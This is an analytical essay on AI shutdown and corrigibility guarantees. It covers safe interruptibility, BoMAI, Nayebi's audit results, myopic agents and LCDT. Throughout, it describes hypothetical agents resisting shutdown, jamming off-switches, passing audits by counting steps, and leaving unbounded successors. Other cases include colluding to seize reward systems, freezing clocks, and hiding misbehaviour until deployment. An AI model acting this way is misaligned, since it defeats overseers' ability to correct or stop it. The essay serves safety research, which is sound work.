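A second limit result concerns agents that people interrupt while they are still learning. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, describes one part of corrigibility as the requirement that interrupted agents not learn to avoid future interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This reduces the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

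Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior rather than an event in its environment. When someone presses the interrupt button, the agent switches with probability θ to a fixed policy, such as stopping. A learner is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 in the limit while the agent's learned behavior approaches what would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. θ may have to start below 1, because if people always stop the agent at the same place, it never learns what lies beyond.

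Whether a learner qualifies depends on how it updates its estimates:

- Q-learning rates an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, whatever it actually does. Interruptions don't distort this estimate, so Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps exploring enough.
- Sarsa uses the action that the agent really takes next, so interruptions lower its estimate. In one example with γ = 0.5, staying in a safe place is worth 1.8. Moving to a place where interruptions succeed at least half the time is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay away from it. A small change to the update rule fixes this.
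- An idealized agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, in which its shortfall vanishes on average over time.
- For policy search, which adjusts the agent's behavior directly, Orseau and Armstrong left the question open. The methods that developers commonly use for reinforcement learning on language models belong to this family.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, points out that designers can make any policy interruptible immediately, although this may change what the agent learns. The button still becomes fully reliable only in the limit. Under one schedule that works for Q-learning, the chance that a press has no effect is *c*/√*n* on the agent's *n*th visit to a state, where designers choose *c* between 0 and 1. With *c* =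 1, the button works 99% of the time after 10,000 visits. With *c* = 0.01, it works that often from the first visit, but the agent then follows its own policy only a hundredth as often in states where the button is pressed, so it learns about those states more slowly. In the proof for the idealized agent, the chance of failure at step *t* is 1/log(*t* + 1), which takes about 10⁴³ steps to fall to 1%.

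Safe interruptibility doesn't require a short horizon. The agent can have any discount factor below 1, and it has no reason to prevent button presses because it plans as if there will be none. It therefore avoids Thornley's First Theorem because it doesn't predict presses, whereas a myopic agent does so because it doesn't care about them. But an agent that plans this way can't prepare for an interruption. If operators switch the warehouse robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it may still pick up a heavy box at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

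The proofs also leave out permanent damage. For Q-learning, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. For the idealized agent they drop this assumption, but they compare the agent with an optimal one that starts from the same history. A robot that has burned down its warehouse therefore still counts as optimal if it acts optimally afterwards.

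### Late decisions and late safety

Consensus protocols and these agents all have guarantees that take effect at an unknown time, but the guarantees concern different things.

| | Holds from the start | Holds only eventually | Possible cost in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus with a GST | agreement and validity | a decision | delay |
| BoMAI | the agent maximizes only this episode's reward | a benign world-model, and reward at the mentor's level | attempts to gain power outside the room |
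| Safely interruptible Q-learning | a press works with probability θ | a press works with near certainty, and interruptions leave no bias | a press that has no effect |

BoMAI's theorem guarantees that the agent uses benign models from some episode onward. No finite stretch of bad behavior, even a million harmful episodes, can contradict it. Eventual benignity is therefore logically the same kind of guarantee as termination, not a safety property in the sense used in distributed computing.

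Distributed computing studies self-stabilizing systems, which can start in any state, however corrupted, and will eventually behave correctly if no further faults occur. This guarantee is enough when temporary errors are tolerable, for example when a network misroutes some messages until its routing tables recover. Self-stabilization is a closer parallel to BoMAI than partial synchrony is, and it shows that eventual safety is useful only if the system can recover from whatever happens before then.

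An agent that gains power outside its room may not leave people that chance. Suppose each unsafe episode carries a 1% risk of an irreversible disaster. The total risk is about 10% over ten such episodes and 63% over a hundred. To keep the total low, designers need a bound on the number of unsafe episodes or a reason to think the risk in each is tiny, and the theorem provides neither. A disaster could also undermine the theorem, which assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. If an agent with the wrong world-model got its stored rewards changed, the change would be evidence for that model.

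Machines cannot detect GST, but agreement holds even before it. BoMAI's operators cannot tell when the agent becomes safe, because a benign model and a dangerous one can predict exactly the same replies and rewards. They would therefore have to rely on the sealed room, the mentor or some other protection throughout. If the Space Requirements Assumption is false, the agent may never become safe.

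## Safety guarantees that hold only for a fixed number of steps

BoMAI becomes safe at an unknown time, with no known bound on the number of unsafe episodes before then. A guarantee for a fixed number of steps instead holds from the first step and ends at a known one. Nayebi gives two such guarantees and proves that no general check can cover an unlimited run.

### No program can check every agent

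The halting problem is to predict whether a given program will stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly for all programs. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite.

Nayebi shows that checking whether an agent will stay corrigible is at least as hard as the halting problem. Suppose an inspector receives a complete description of an agent and its environment, and must decide whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. For any program P, we can build an agent that does nothing but run P internally, and disables its off-switch if P stops. This agent violates corrigibility exactly if P stops, so an inspector that was right about every agent could determine whether any program stops.

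An inspector who simulates an agent for more and more steps, with every possible outcome of any random choices, will eventually find a violation of corrigibility if one is possible. If the agent is safe, the search never ends, so the inspector never confirms this. A machine in an asynchronous network has the same difficulty when it waits for a message from a sender that may have crashed.

More powerful inspectors would still fail. Imagine an oracle, a device that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs. It could settle the matter for ordinary agents, but not for agents that can consult the oracle themselves. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) includes a proof of the underlying fact, that a halting oracle lifts the limit of computation by exactly one level. Nayebi places current proposals for overseeing advanced AI, such as debates between AI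 systems, at or below the level of such an oracle. (Nayebi's classification of the problem seems to confuse the unsafe agents with the safe ones, but the impossibility does not depend on it.)

Designers can still prove that some agents are safe, and can restrict themselves to agents that come with a proof. An agent that prints one word and stops, for example, is easy to check. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. If an agent and its environment had only 300 bits of memory between them and made no random choices, they would have to repeat an earlier state within 2³⁰⁰ steps. Their behavior would repeat from then on, so an inspector could stop there. But 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰, which is too many steps to check in practice.

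*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that combine a fixed language model with a general computing device. Limits on context, values and running time make safety decidable, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

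### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi's finite-horizon result sounds much more hopeful. The inspector chooses a number of steps, H, and checks only whether the agent has any chance of violating corrigibility within them. H may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the agent's description. Nayebi places this check in randomized polynomial time, the class of problems that a fast program using random numbers can solve with a small chance of error on every input.

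In the proof, the inspector runs many H-step simulations of the agent and estimates the share that contain a violation. It declares the agent safe if the estimate is below 1/4. Nayebi allows the estimate to be off by as much as 1/2, which is too much for a cut-off of 1/4, but running a few times as many simulations would fix this.

A more serious problem is that the definition of safety requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. An agent that disables its off-switch in 10% of runs is unsafe by this definition, yet the inspector will almost always declare it safe. The proof therefore gives a fast way to distinguish agents that never fail from agents that fail at least half the time, which is a much easier task than the one in the proposition.

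Lowering the cut-off helps only up to a point, because a lower probability takes more runs to test. If 3,000 simulated runs contain no violation, the inspector can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation in each run is below one in a thousand. The same confidence that it is below one in a million requires about 3 million runs without a violation, and no number of clean runs can show that the probability is zero.

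A cleverer test is unlikely to close this gap. Suppose an agent picks random values for the 100 yes-or-no variables in a logical formula and disables its off-switch only when those values make the formula true. The agent is perfectly safe exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true. If only one choice does, the chance of a violation is about 1 in 10³⁰. A fast check that was right about every such agent would therefore solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

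Nayebi also wants the check to protect private data, so a mechanism adds random noise to each result before the inspector sees it. This makes rare failures much harder to find. With the least noise that the proof covers, distinguishing a 0.1% failure probability from zero with 95% reliability takes about 22 million runs, compared with 3,000 without noise. Nayebi describes the check as a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only the verdict. However, in the construction the developer sends no messages and the inspector runs the whole test, so the inspector must already be able to run or query the agent.

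A useful statistical test is still possible if the inspector has an accurate simulation of the environment, including the people in it. Nayebi compares suitable values of H to the length of current red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior over thousands of tokens (pieces of text).

### An agent with five ranked objectives

Nayebi's other guarantee covers agents whose reward is a weighted sum of five scores. In each round, the agent can act immediately and bypass its off-switch, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits and the person refuses, it is switched off under the model's rules. The example weights in this table meet Nayebi's conditions for a single round.

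| Objective | Score in each round | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off unasked | 7 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 |
| Low impact | 0, minus side effects of up to 1 | 3 |
| Task | between −1 and +1 | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval, its deference score falls from +1 to −1 and it loses 14 points. It could gain at most 13 points from the other objectives (8 for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task), so waiting is better by at least 1. By similar calculations, telling the truth beats lying by at least 3, and avoiding a side effect beats causing one by at least 1 if designers count every side effect in full. An agent that maximizes this reward for one round always waits, tells the truth and avoids side effects.

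Real agents plan imperfectly and learn rewards with some error. Let ε be the amount by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one, plus four times the largest error in its learned reward. The chance of failure in one round is then at most ε times the sum of the inverses of the three margins. With margins of 1, 3 and 1 and an ε of 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 2.3% per round.

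For T rounds with discount factor γ, the bound becomes

Pr(failure) ≤ ε_γ · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)).

Here ε_γ again measures the agent's errors, and C shrinks as the margins widen. The sum in brackets, the horizon factor, appears because the theorem measures the quality of the agent's plan from the first round. At γ = 0.1, a mistake in the third round lowers the plan's value only a hundredth as much as the same mistake in the first, so it can be a hundred times as likely in the third round for the same small total shortfall.

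The bound grows in proportion to the errors but exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, the horizon factor is 111 for three rounds and about 1.1 billion for ten. If the agent makes no errors, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.

The theorem also includes a measure of lost human control, which runs from 0 (full control) to 1 (none). If no failure occurs, the chance that this measure exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, the bound is 96%, so it guarantees very little. The bound is weak because the theorem allows the measure to change by as much as 1 in a single round. If it could change by at most 0.1, the same inequality would give a bound of about 1.7%.

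### Why the bound needs an impatient agent

The ranking of the objectives is reliable within a round, but violations of a low-ranked objective can add up over several rounds and outweigh a higher-ranked one. With the weights in the table, acting without approval loses the agent 14 points. Suppose that doing so would also prevent full side effects in each of the next five rounds, which would otherwise lose it 3 points per round. At γ = 0.99, preventing them is worth about 14.6 points, so the agent acts without approval. At γ = 0.09, preventing side effects in every later round is worth only about 0.3 points.

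The theorem rules out such trades by requiring each margin to exceed the most that all later rounds together could be worth. If W is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score, each margin must exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). In the example, W is 20 and the smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/41.

Other weights allow a higher γ, but not by much. Write α₄ for the weight on low impact.

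1. The margin for avoiding side effects is less than α₄, because the score for low impact can change by at most 1 and the task's possible gain counts against it.
2. The three objectives ranked above low impact have larger weights, so W is more than 4α₄.
3. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which means that γ must be below 1/9.

The margin for deference makes the limit on γ stricter. To widen the margin, designers have to raise the weight on deference, which also raises W. The best choice of weights gives deference about twice the weight of each of the next three objectives and gives the task almost none. Even with these weights, γ must be below 1/11, so the guarantee narrowly excludes the example of γ = 0.1.

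The version published in 2026 keeps these conditions. The appendix to the first version gives a limit of 1/3 when every side effect counts in full, but that figure accounts only for the growth of α₄, not for the larger weights that must stay above it. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests that designers clip the rewards, or cap their size. If the cap is the same in every round, clipping cannot raise the limit above 1/2, because no margin can exceed the full range of the clipped reward.

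An agent with γ below 1/11 gives all later rounds together less than a tenth of the weight of the current one, so it would turn down 10 units in the next round to keep 1 unit now. Lowering γ further makes the margins easier to satisfy but increases the horizon factor. The table shows the horizon factor's limits as γ rises toward 1/11, and the resulting bound if ε_γ · C is one in a million.

| Rounds | Horizon factor, at least | Bound on the chance of failure, at least |
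|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 133 | 0.013% |
| 5 | 16,105 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 1.9 million | none (above 100%) |
| 10 | 2.6 billion | none (above 100%) |

These are limits of the proof, and agents of this design may behave much better than it guarantees. If the agent's plan were nearly optimal from every round onward, rather than only from the first, the horizon factor would be just T. Training would then have to achieve more, since the agent would need to plan well even in situations it rarely reaches.

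The limit on γ might also be avoidable. If the agent can always wait, tell the truth and avoid side effects, whatever happened earlier, then breaking a rule now can improve only its later task scores. At γ = 0.99, weighting low impact 200 times as heavily as the task would be enough to outweigh those gains. But this argument requires that the objectives never conflict, which Nayebi's theorem does not assume.

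### Joining one window to the next

In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi recommended repeated audits, each limited to polynomial time, because no general safety filter exists. Operators could check that the agent is safe for the next H steps, let it run for that long, and then check again. Whether this makes a long run safe depends on how the risks add up and on what the agent carries from one H-step window to the next.

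If each ten-minute window has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over an eight-hour day and 76% over thirty such days. Keeping the thirty-day total below 1% requires a risk of at most 0.0007% per window, and checking that takes about 430,000 simulated runs without a failure before each window. For a run with no planned end, the permitted risk per window has to keep shrinking, so the audits need more and more simulated runs. The chance that an audit gives the operators a wrong result also adds up across windows.

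These calculations assume that each audit starts from the situation the agent is really in. Suppose an agent counts its steps and disables its off-switch at step 1,001. An audit of 1,000 steps from a fresh start will pass it every time. Operators can deal with this in two ways:

- They can restore the agent and its surroundings to the same starting point before every window, so that one good audit applies to all of them. This rules out any project that depends on earlier work.
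- They can copy the agent's current memory and surroundings into the simulation before each audit. This allows longer projects, but the simulation has to include every file, message and person that the agent has affected.

A safe window can also end with harm already unavoidable. A car about to go off a cliff hasn't crashed yet, but an inspection at that moment is too late to prevent the crash. To prove that a process never goes wrong, computer scientists often look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every window preserves. If the condition also rules out a violation during the next window, the process is safe forever. The halting argument implies that no program can find such a condition for every safe agent, but designers may be able to design an agent to satisfy one.

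Corrigibility is a promising part of such a condition. If the agent has not interfered with its off-switch during a window, people can still switch it off when the next audit fails, before another window begins. An audit for some other property, such as not having harmed anyone so far, would not give them this option.

Successor agents make this harder. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every agent that the first one starts to be corrigible in all future rounds. If these rounds have no fixed end, an inspector can't tell whether starting a successor at step 3 is a violation without knowing everything the successor will ever do. This is the same undecidable question, even though the audit covers only H steps. If the inspector counts only violations within those steps, an agent can pass the audit and leave behind a successor that misbehaves later.

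Nayebi's multi-step theorem avoids the problem by assuming that successors inherit the same five objectives. Operators could instead forbid successors or have each one expire with the window. Auditing the agent and its successors separately is not enough. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, one agent may save an access key in a shared folder, and another may run any program it finds there with whatever keys are available. An agent that leaves notes for its own next window can create the same kind of problem.

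An attacker could also change the agent after an audit, which would leave the audit out of date until the next one. Shorter windows reduce this exposure, but operators have to audit more often.

### One good window or every window

Partial synchrony also needs its main assumption for only a limited time, 16 rounds after GST in the earlier three-machine example. The limited period serves a different purpose in a guarantee of H safe steps.

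The consensus protocol needs only one sufficiently long period of good timing, because its decisions are final, whereas an agent in continuous operation must be safe in every window. In a single bad window, the agent may disable its shutdown switch or start a successor that ignores shutdown commands, and safe behavior in the other windows may not undo this.

Operators can keep the agent off until it passes its next audit, so a late or inconclusive audit only delays its use. But if a dangerous agent passes by mistake, it will be allowed to run. The consensus protocol has no equivalent weakness, because its machines never have to detect whether the network has become reliable.

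The comparison is closest when a task fits into one window. If the agent finishes within H steps, shuts down and leaves no successor running, its shutdown is final, like a consensus decision, and no later window needs a guarantee.

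## Why a capable agent might not stay within its bound

Every guarantee that relies on a short horizon, a deadline or a fixed term assumes that the agent keeps the bound its designers gave it. A common objection is that a capable agent will get around the bound as it would any other obstacle. The usual reply is correct that an agent has no motive of its own to remove the bound if it places no value on the time after the bound, but the objection covers at least six separate mechanisms, and most of them need no such motive.

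### What an agent would gain from a longer horizon

The laundry robot earns 1 unit for each minute of folding during a ten-minute term. If it could rewrite its own code, it could make itself care about the next ten years. But the new version would spend, say, two minutes of the term preparing for those years, so the current robot would expect 8 units from the change instead of 10 and would leave its code alone.

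In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied this kind of choice for reinforcement learning agents in general. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by the goals it would have then could switch to goals that are easier to achieve.

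"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's current goal. If a change makes no difference during the ten minutes, the robot has no reason to make it or to prevent it. So the reply shows that the agent has no motive to change its bound, but it doesn't show that the agent will protect that bound.

The lack of a long-term motive still makes an AI somewhat safer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems with unwanted goals, uses the term fitness-seekers for AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluation, such as an AI that wants a high reward for the current episode. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, many of these AIs would not care what happens years from now, so they have little reason to sabotage the safety of later systems. An AI with a single long-term goal might begin such sabotage early and carry it out patiently.

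### Resistance gets cheaper with skill

A bounded agent that cares at all about the next step will resist shutdown once resisting takes little enough time and effort. davidad makes this point about a robot with a ten-minute planning horizon. If taking over the world takes at least a day, the robot has no reason to begin, but it may well secure itself against shutdown if that takes two minutes.

In the earlier example, a press two minutes from now would lose the robot 8 units, and the robot spent those two minutes disabling the button if the chance of a press was above 25%. A more skilled robot with the same horizon that needs only 30 seconds disables the button if the chance is above 6.25%, and one with the same horizon that needs one second does so if the chance is above about 0.2%.

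Discounting has the same weakness, because even a very impatient agent will give up a little work to stay on. Designers who choose the discount factor γ by measuring how much work an agent loses when it interferes with shutdown would have to measure again each time the agent improves.

The missing motive doesn't help here, because the reward the robot protects lies inside its bound. A better reply is that the bound limits how much reward the robot has to protect. If the term lasted three minutes instead of ten, the robot could lose only 1 unit, and even the 30-second version would disable the button only if the chance of a press were above 50%. Operators can also place the switch where the robot can't easily reach it. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), myopic agents also seem more likely to give up power once they are done with it. The laundry robot has no reason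 to defend its disabled button after minute ten, though it also has no reason to repair it.

How reassuring the bound is depends on what the agent can do within it, and the agent may understand the bound differently from its designers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match one conversation or task. An AI that expects a reward after building one piece of software has few actions in which to take control of anything. If it instead treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a much more realistic way to secure the reward.

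Redwood Research expects that this would eventually happen with sufficiently capable fitness-seekers. Their goals are modest, and people could satisfy many of them with few resources. But people are unpredictable, so a skilled enough AI may be able to get even a modest reward more reliably by taking control. Redwood suggests that developers give such AIs most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate. It expects this to extend the period of safety, but not to work at every level of capability.

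### Successors without a deadline

A bounded agent has no reason to put bounds on the things it builds. Suppose the laundry robot writes a helper program that sorts socks. Adding a rule that stops the helper after ten minutes would take another five seconds of programming, which the robot could use to do about 0.08 units of folding. The robot gains nothing from the rule, so it leaves it out. The helper keeps running, with whatever access to the house it was given.

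The robot has no reason to want the helper to outlast it, but it has no reason to want the helper to stop either, so any slight advantage determines which helper it chooses. If a general-purpose helper with long-term goals sorts socks a little faster than a bounded one, the robot picks the general-purpose one. Soares and colleagues found the same indifference with their corrected utility function.

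An agent that is indifferent to whether its successors have a time limit will probably build them without one. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) argues that long-term goals are simpler because they don't need a duration. For example, a goal of collecting stamps is easier to specify than a goal of collecting stamps until 11:59 pm today. The argument is about goals that emerge in training, but it applies at least as well to an agent building a successor in a hurry.

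Designers can respond by widening what counts as being off. Under davidad's timer, the robot could lose 1,000 units unless it and everything it started are off at the deadline. Five seconds of programming would then be worthwhile even if they lowered the chance of a helper still running at the deadline by only one in ten thousand. But it can be hard to decide what the robot started. A helper process clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a set of instructions that a person follows a week later does.

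### Trade with parties that look further ahead

Other agents who care about the distant future may offer a bounded agent something it wants now in exchange for serving their long-term goals. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth raised this problem for the shutdown timer. The laundry robot might build a long-lived AI to seize resources, and promise those future resources to someone in exchange for help folding the laundry now. davidad agreed that the timer does nothing to prevent such trades. It only avoids the additional incentives that an unlimited horizon would create.

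An agent with a short horizon may work for others in return for very little. Suppose a robot folds one shirt a minute, and a stranger offers to fold three shirts in return for a copy of the house's access key, which takes the robot a minute to make. The robot comes out two shirts ahead. The key may be worth thousands of times more to the stranger, but the robot ignores that value because it arises after the robot's term. Redwood Research warns that developers can easily satisfy such an AI, but so can a thief or another AI with long-term ambitions.

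This kind of deal needs some way to bind the robot. If the stranger folds the shirts today in return for help next week, the robot has no reason to keep its promise. It has to hand over something at once, such as the key, or build something that will deliver later, as in Wentworth's example. Designers can therefore limit the problem by preventing the agent from transferring access or starting lasting programs, because it would then have little to offer.

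Bounded agents could also trade among themselves. Suppose robot A runs from minute 0 to minute 10, robot B from 5 to 15 and robot C from 10 to 20, and each cares only about its own ten minutes. Robot A seizes some computing power that will last for years. At minute 9 it trades this to B for help with its last shirts, and at minute 14 B trades it to C. How much help B will give depends on what C will offer, and so on down the chain. A therefore benefits if the computing power lasts, much as an investor who plans to sell a share next year benefits from the company's prospects for the decade after.

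Developers could build such chains deliberately. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* aims to get long-term forecasts from a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. The developers ask the model what it will predict at the next time step, and reward it according to the prediction it then makes. Only the last prediction is rewarded according to the real outcome. With yearly steps, a chain of ten one-year incentives produces a ten-year forecast.

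Suppose several short-sighted agents collude to seize control of the system that assigns rewards. The one that ends up in control can reward the others, but it no longer needs their help, so it has no selfish reason to do so. This is an obstacle to collusion if the others foresee it. Philosophers call the problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a stranded traveler who promises to pay for a lift once in town, but gets no lift if the driver foresees that he won't pay. Redwood Research doesn't find this obstacle very reassuring, because an agent with full control of the rewards would give up almost nothing by rewarding the others. Even a slight regard for them, or a habit of keeping deals that require little of it, would be enough for it to reward them.

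Even without any contact, an AI might act on the expectation that whoever holds power in the future will reward past actions that helped them. Redwood Research calls this plausible but quite uncertain. The prospect of such a reward could influence an agent that cares about the reward for the current episode, whenever someone enters it, but not an agent that ignores everything after a certain date. BoMAI had the same weakness if it believed its reward was a number stored in memory a year later.

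Even if an agent has no motive of its own to look past its bound, a stranger can give it one by offering a payment that arrives within the bound. Developers might reduce this risk by training agents to respond only to rewards that the developers administer, as Redwood proposes, or by making their own offers more attractive and more credible than a stranger's.

### Doubt about the clock

Even a strict deadline depends on the agent's beliefs about the time. Suppose the laundry robot's clock reads ten minutes, but the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that only eight have passed. It then expects to gain 0.1 units by continuing and nothing by stopping, so a robot with a plain deadline will keep folding.

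davidad's timer reverses this, because it penalizes the robot for being on too late. With a penalty of 1,000 units, the robot stops as soon as another minute of folding, worth 1 unit, would raise its chance of missing the deadline by more than 0.1 percentage points. A bad clock then leads to unfolded shirts.

But the penalty makes the robot's doubt about whether it has really shut down more dangerous. If its off-switch jams once in 200 attempts, it expects to lose 5 units to the penalty. Suppose it can spend two minutes building a watcher, a second device that cuts the power if the robot is still on. Building it loses 2 units but avoids an expected loss of nearly 5, so the robot builds it. The watcher has to outlast the robot, and the robot has a reason to make the watcher hard to interfere with.

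davidad replies that the incentive to build such a thing will be too weak if designers keep the penalty moderate. At 100 units, the jamming switch costs the robot only 0.5 units on average, which doesn't justify two minutes of work. The price is a weaker guarantee, since the limit on the chance of a late shutdown rises from 1.5% to 10.5%. The reply also assumes that the robot has something better to do. If it finishes the laundry with three minutes to spare, the watcher costs it nothing.

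A bound can also fail because of how it defines time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* mentions that an AI could find ways to stop and start its internal clock. Suppose the designers write the deadline as a rule that rewards count only while a step counter reads less than 10. A robot that freezes the counter at 9 can collect rewards for years. It is still within its bound as written, because its goal refers to the counter and not to real time. Designers can avoid this particular failure by tying the deadline to a clock outside the robot.

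### Agents that reason about their other selves

An agent can also act far-sightedly because of how it reasons about its choices, even if it cares only about the present. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) give the example of a button that earns the agent who presses it +1 in the current episode but gives the agent in the next episode −10. Each agent cares only about its own episode.

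Pressing is the obvious choice, because the previous agent's action is already settled and pressing always adds 1. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasons exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed too, which makes its total 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor also refrained, which makes its total 0. Refraining looks better by 9, so the agent gives up a reward now and its successor benefits. This reasoning is called superrationality.

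The agent doesn't need to be sure that it has a predecessor that chooses as it does. If the probability of this is *p*, pressing changes the agent's expected total by 1 − 10*p*, so it refrains whenever *p* is above 10%. Even the first agent, which gains nothing by refraining, may refrain if it doesn't know that it is the first.

Xu and Hubinger use the button as a simple model of deception, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can do something else later. They want agents that reliably press it. The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Suppose each day's laundry robot cares only about its own day, but can spend a minute jamming the off-switch for the next day's robot, which would save that robot three minutes of interruptions. If a robot must decide before it can check the switch, and believes that yesterday's robot decided the same way, jamming appears to gain it two minutes.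 The switch then stays jammed from day to day.

In another version of the example, the agent doesn't know which step it is in. Pressing the button still gives it +1, but every agent after step 1,000 now gets −10, including the one that presses if it is past that step. The agent will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. If it thinks it is equally likely to be at any of 1,100 steps, the chance is about 9% and it presses. With 1,200 steps, the chance is about 17% and it doesn't. This doesn't require superrationality, since the agent is only protecting itself. An AI that can't tell training from deployment might behave well for a similar reason, if it has much more to gain in deployment.

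*Non-myopia stories* points out that training on short episodes selects against deals between an agent and its other selves if those deals lower the current reward. An agent that refrains from pressing gets 1 less reward than it could have, so training pushes it toward pressing. This selection stops when training ends. It also doesn't work against deals that raise the current reward, for instance by making a deceptive agent look better.

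Xu and Hubinger consider giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, or rule for making choices. Such an agent would always defect against its copies, break its deals with them and never doubt which step it is in. It would also never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action causes, meets most of these requirements. It fails the last one because the agent can often do better by becoming one that keeps deals with its copies. A bound partly limits this problem, since the agent would make the change only if the deals benefited it before the bound. A reader of the proposal objected that certainty about one's own situation is not enough, since an agent could be certain that it is in a simulation.

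### A decision theory that leaves other agents out

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, proposed a repair called "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). An LCDT agent starts with a diagram of causes and effects that includes its own decision. It cuts the last link of every path that leads from its decision to a decision by any other agent, including its own future self. It then picks the best action as if it could not influence any of those decisions.

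One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems has a training stage, where an overseer watches, and a deployment stage, where nobody does. The agent can't tell which stage it is in. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the run, while behaving well leads to deployment, where misbehaving earns 4 and behaving well earns 0. An agent that always misbehaves gets 1. The best fixed policy is to misbehave with probability 5/8, which earns about 1.56 on average, so an agent that plans for the whole run will sometimes hide its intentions. The LCDT agent always misbehaves, because it assumes that it can't affect the overseer and so sees no gain in behaving well. They want this result because it lets developers catch the problem in training.

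"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" acknowledges that the method severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it assumes its actions can't influence that person's decisions. According to the paper, LCDT will probably be useful mainly for simulating how people reason, which doesn't require influencing anyone. The method also requires a model of the world that marks which parts are agents. If the model describes a person as a collection of mechanical parts, the agent may deceive that person freely.

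Critics found further problems with LCDT. Joe Collman gave the example of an agent that burns a kite while somebody is flying it. The agent assumes it can't change what the person does, so it must expect them to go on steering a kite that no longer exists. The same assumption makes it miss side effects. It might delete itself to free disk space, believing its future self would still work as before. Hubinger accepted this, but replied that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not one that behaves well. Such an agent would make these mistakes openly in training, where developers could correct them.

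Collman also pointed out that an accurate simulation of people would itself contain agents, so an LCDT agent would think it had no influence over parts of its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. Steven Byrnes saw a dilemma in plans with several steps. If the agent assumes it will do nothing after the current step, it can't think a problem through, but if it assumes it will carry on sensibly, long-term planning returns. Koen Holtman judged LCDT useful but imperfect, about as good as a time limit or steep discounting. Another commenter noted that a hostile party could simulate 1,000 copies of the agent and use a simple program to reward them for a particular action. The program isn't an agent, so an LCDT agent would still think it could influence what the program does.

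For shutdown, LCDT would remove the incentive to mislead the person at the button, since the agent would think it couldn't affect whether that person presses it. But LCDT might not stop the agent from cutting the wire, because the path from the wire to the robot's power supply contains no other agent, and whether the later folding counts as a future decision depends on how someone draws the diagram.

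### Training may produce a longer horizon than it rewards

So far the agent has had the bound that its designers intended. But designers shape a trained agent's goals only indirectly, by rewarding behavior, and an agent that earns rewards over short episodes may still learn to care about what happens after them. *Non-myopia stories* collects several ways this could happen, besides the simplicity of goals without an end date:

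- A person rates each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. The agent learns to forecast user growth and aim for it, so it has a long-term aim although each episode is short.
- Developers train 100 stamp collectors on daily rewards, and every 50 days they replace the worst half with copies of the best half. The copying favors collectors that give up stamps today for more stamps later in the 50 days.
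- A language model imitates a person or a fictional character with long-term plans, and acts on those plans.

A longer horizon can also raise the reward directly. Suppose a stamp collector gets a reward for every stamp but has come to care only about blue ones. If 100 stamps are available each day and 30 are blue, a collector that cares only about today takes only those 30. One that wants blue stamps forever has a reason to collect all 100, because otherwise training will change its goal. The second collector earns more than three times as much reward, so training favors it. Training could correct the goal instead, but *Non-myopia stories* suggests that lengthening the horizon may be easier.

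The best reply is that training will tend to remove effort spent on the distant future, because that effort usually reduces performance in the current episode. This seems right for most wasteful long-term plans, but it doesn't apply to long-term aims that leave performance in training unchanged or improve it, as with the blue stamps. Only experiments can show how often trained systems acquire such aims.

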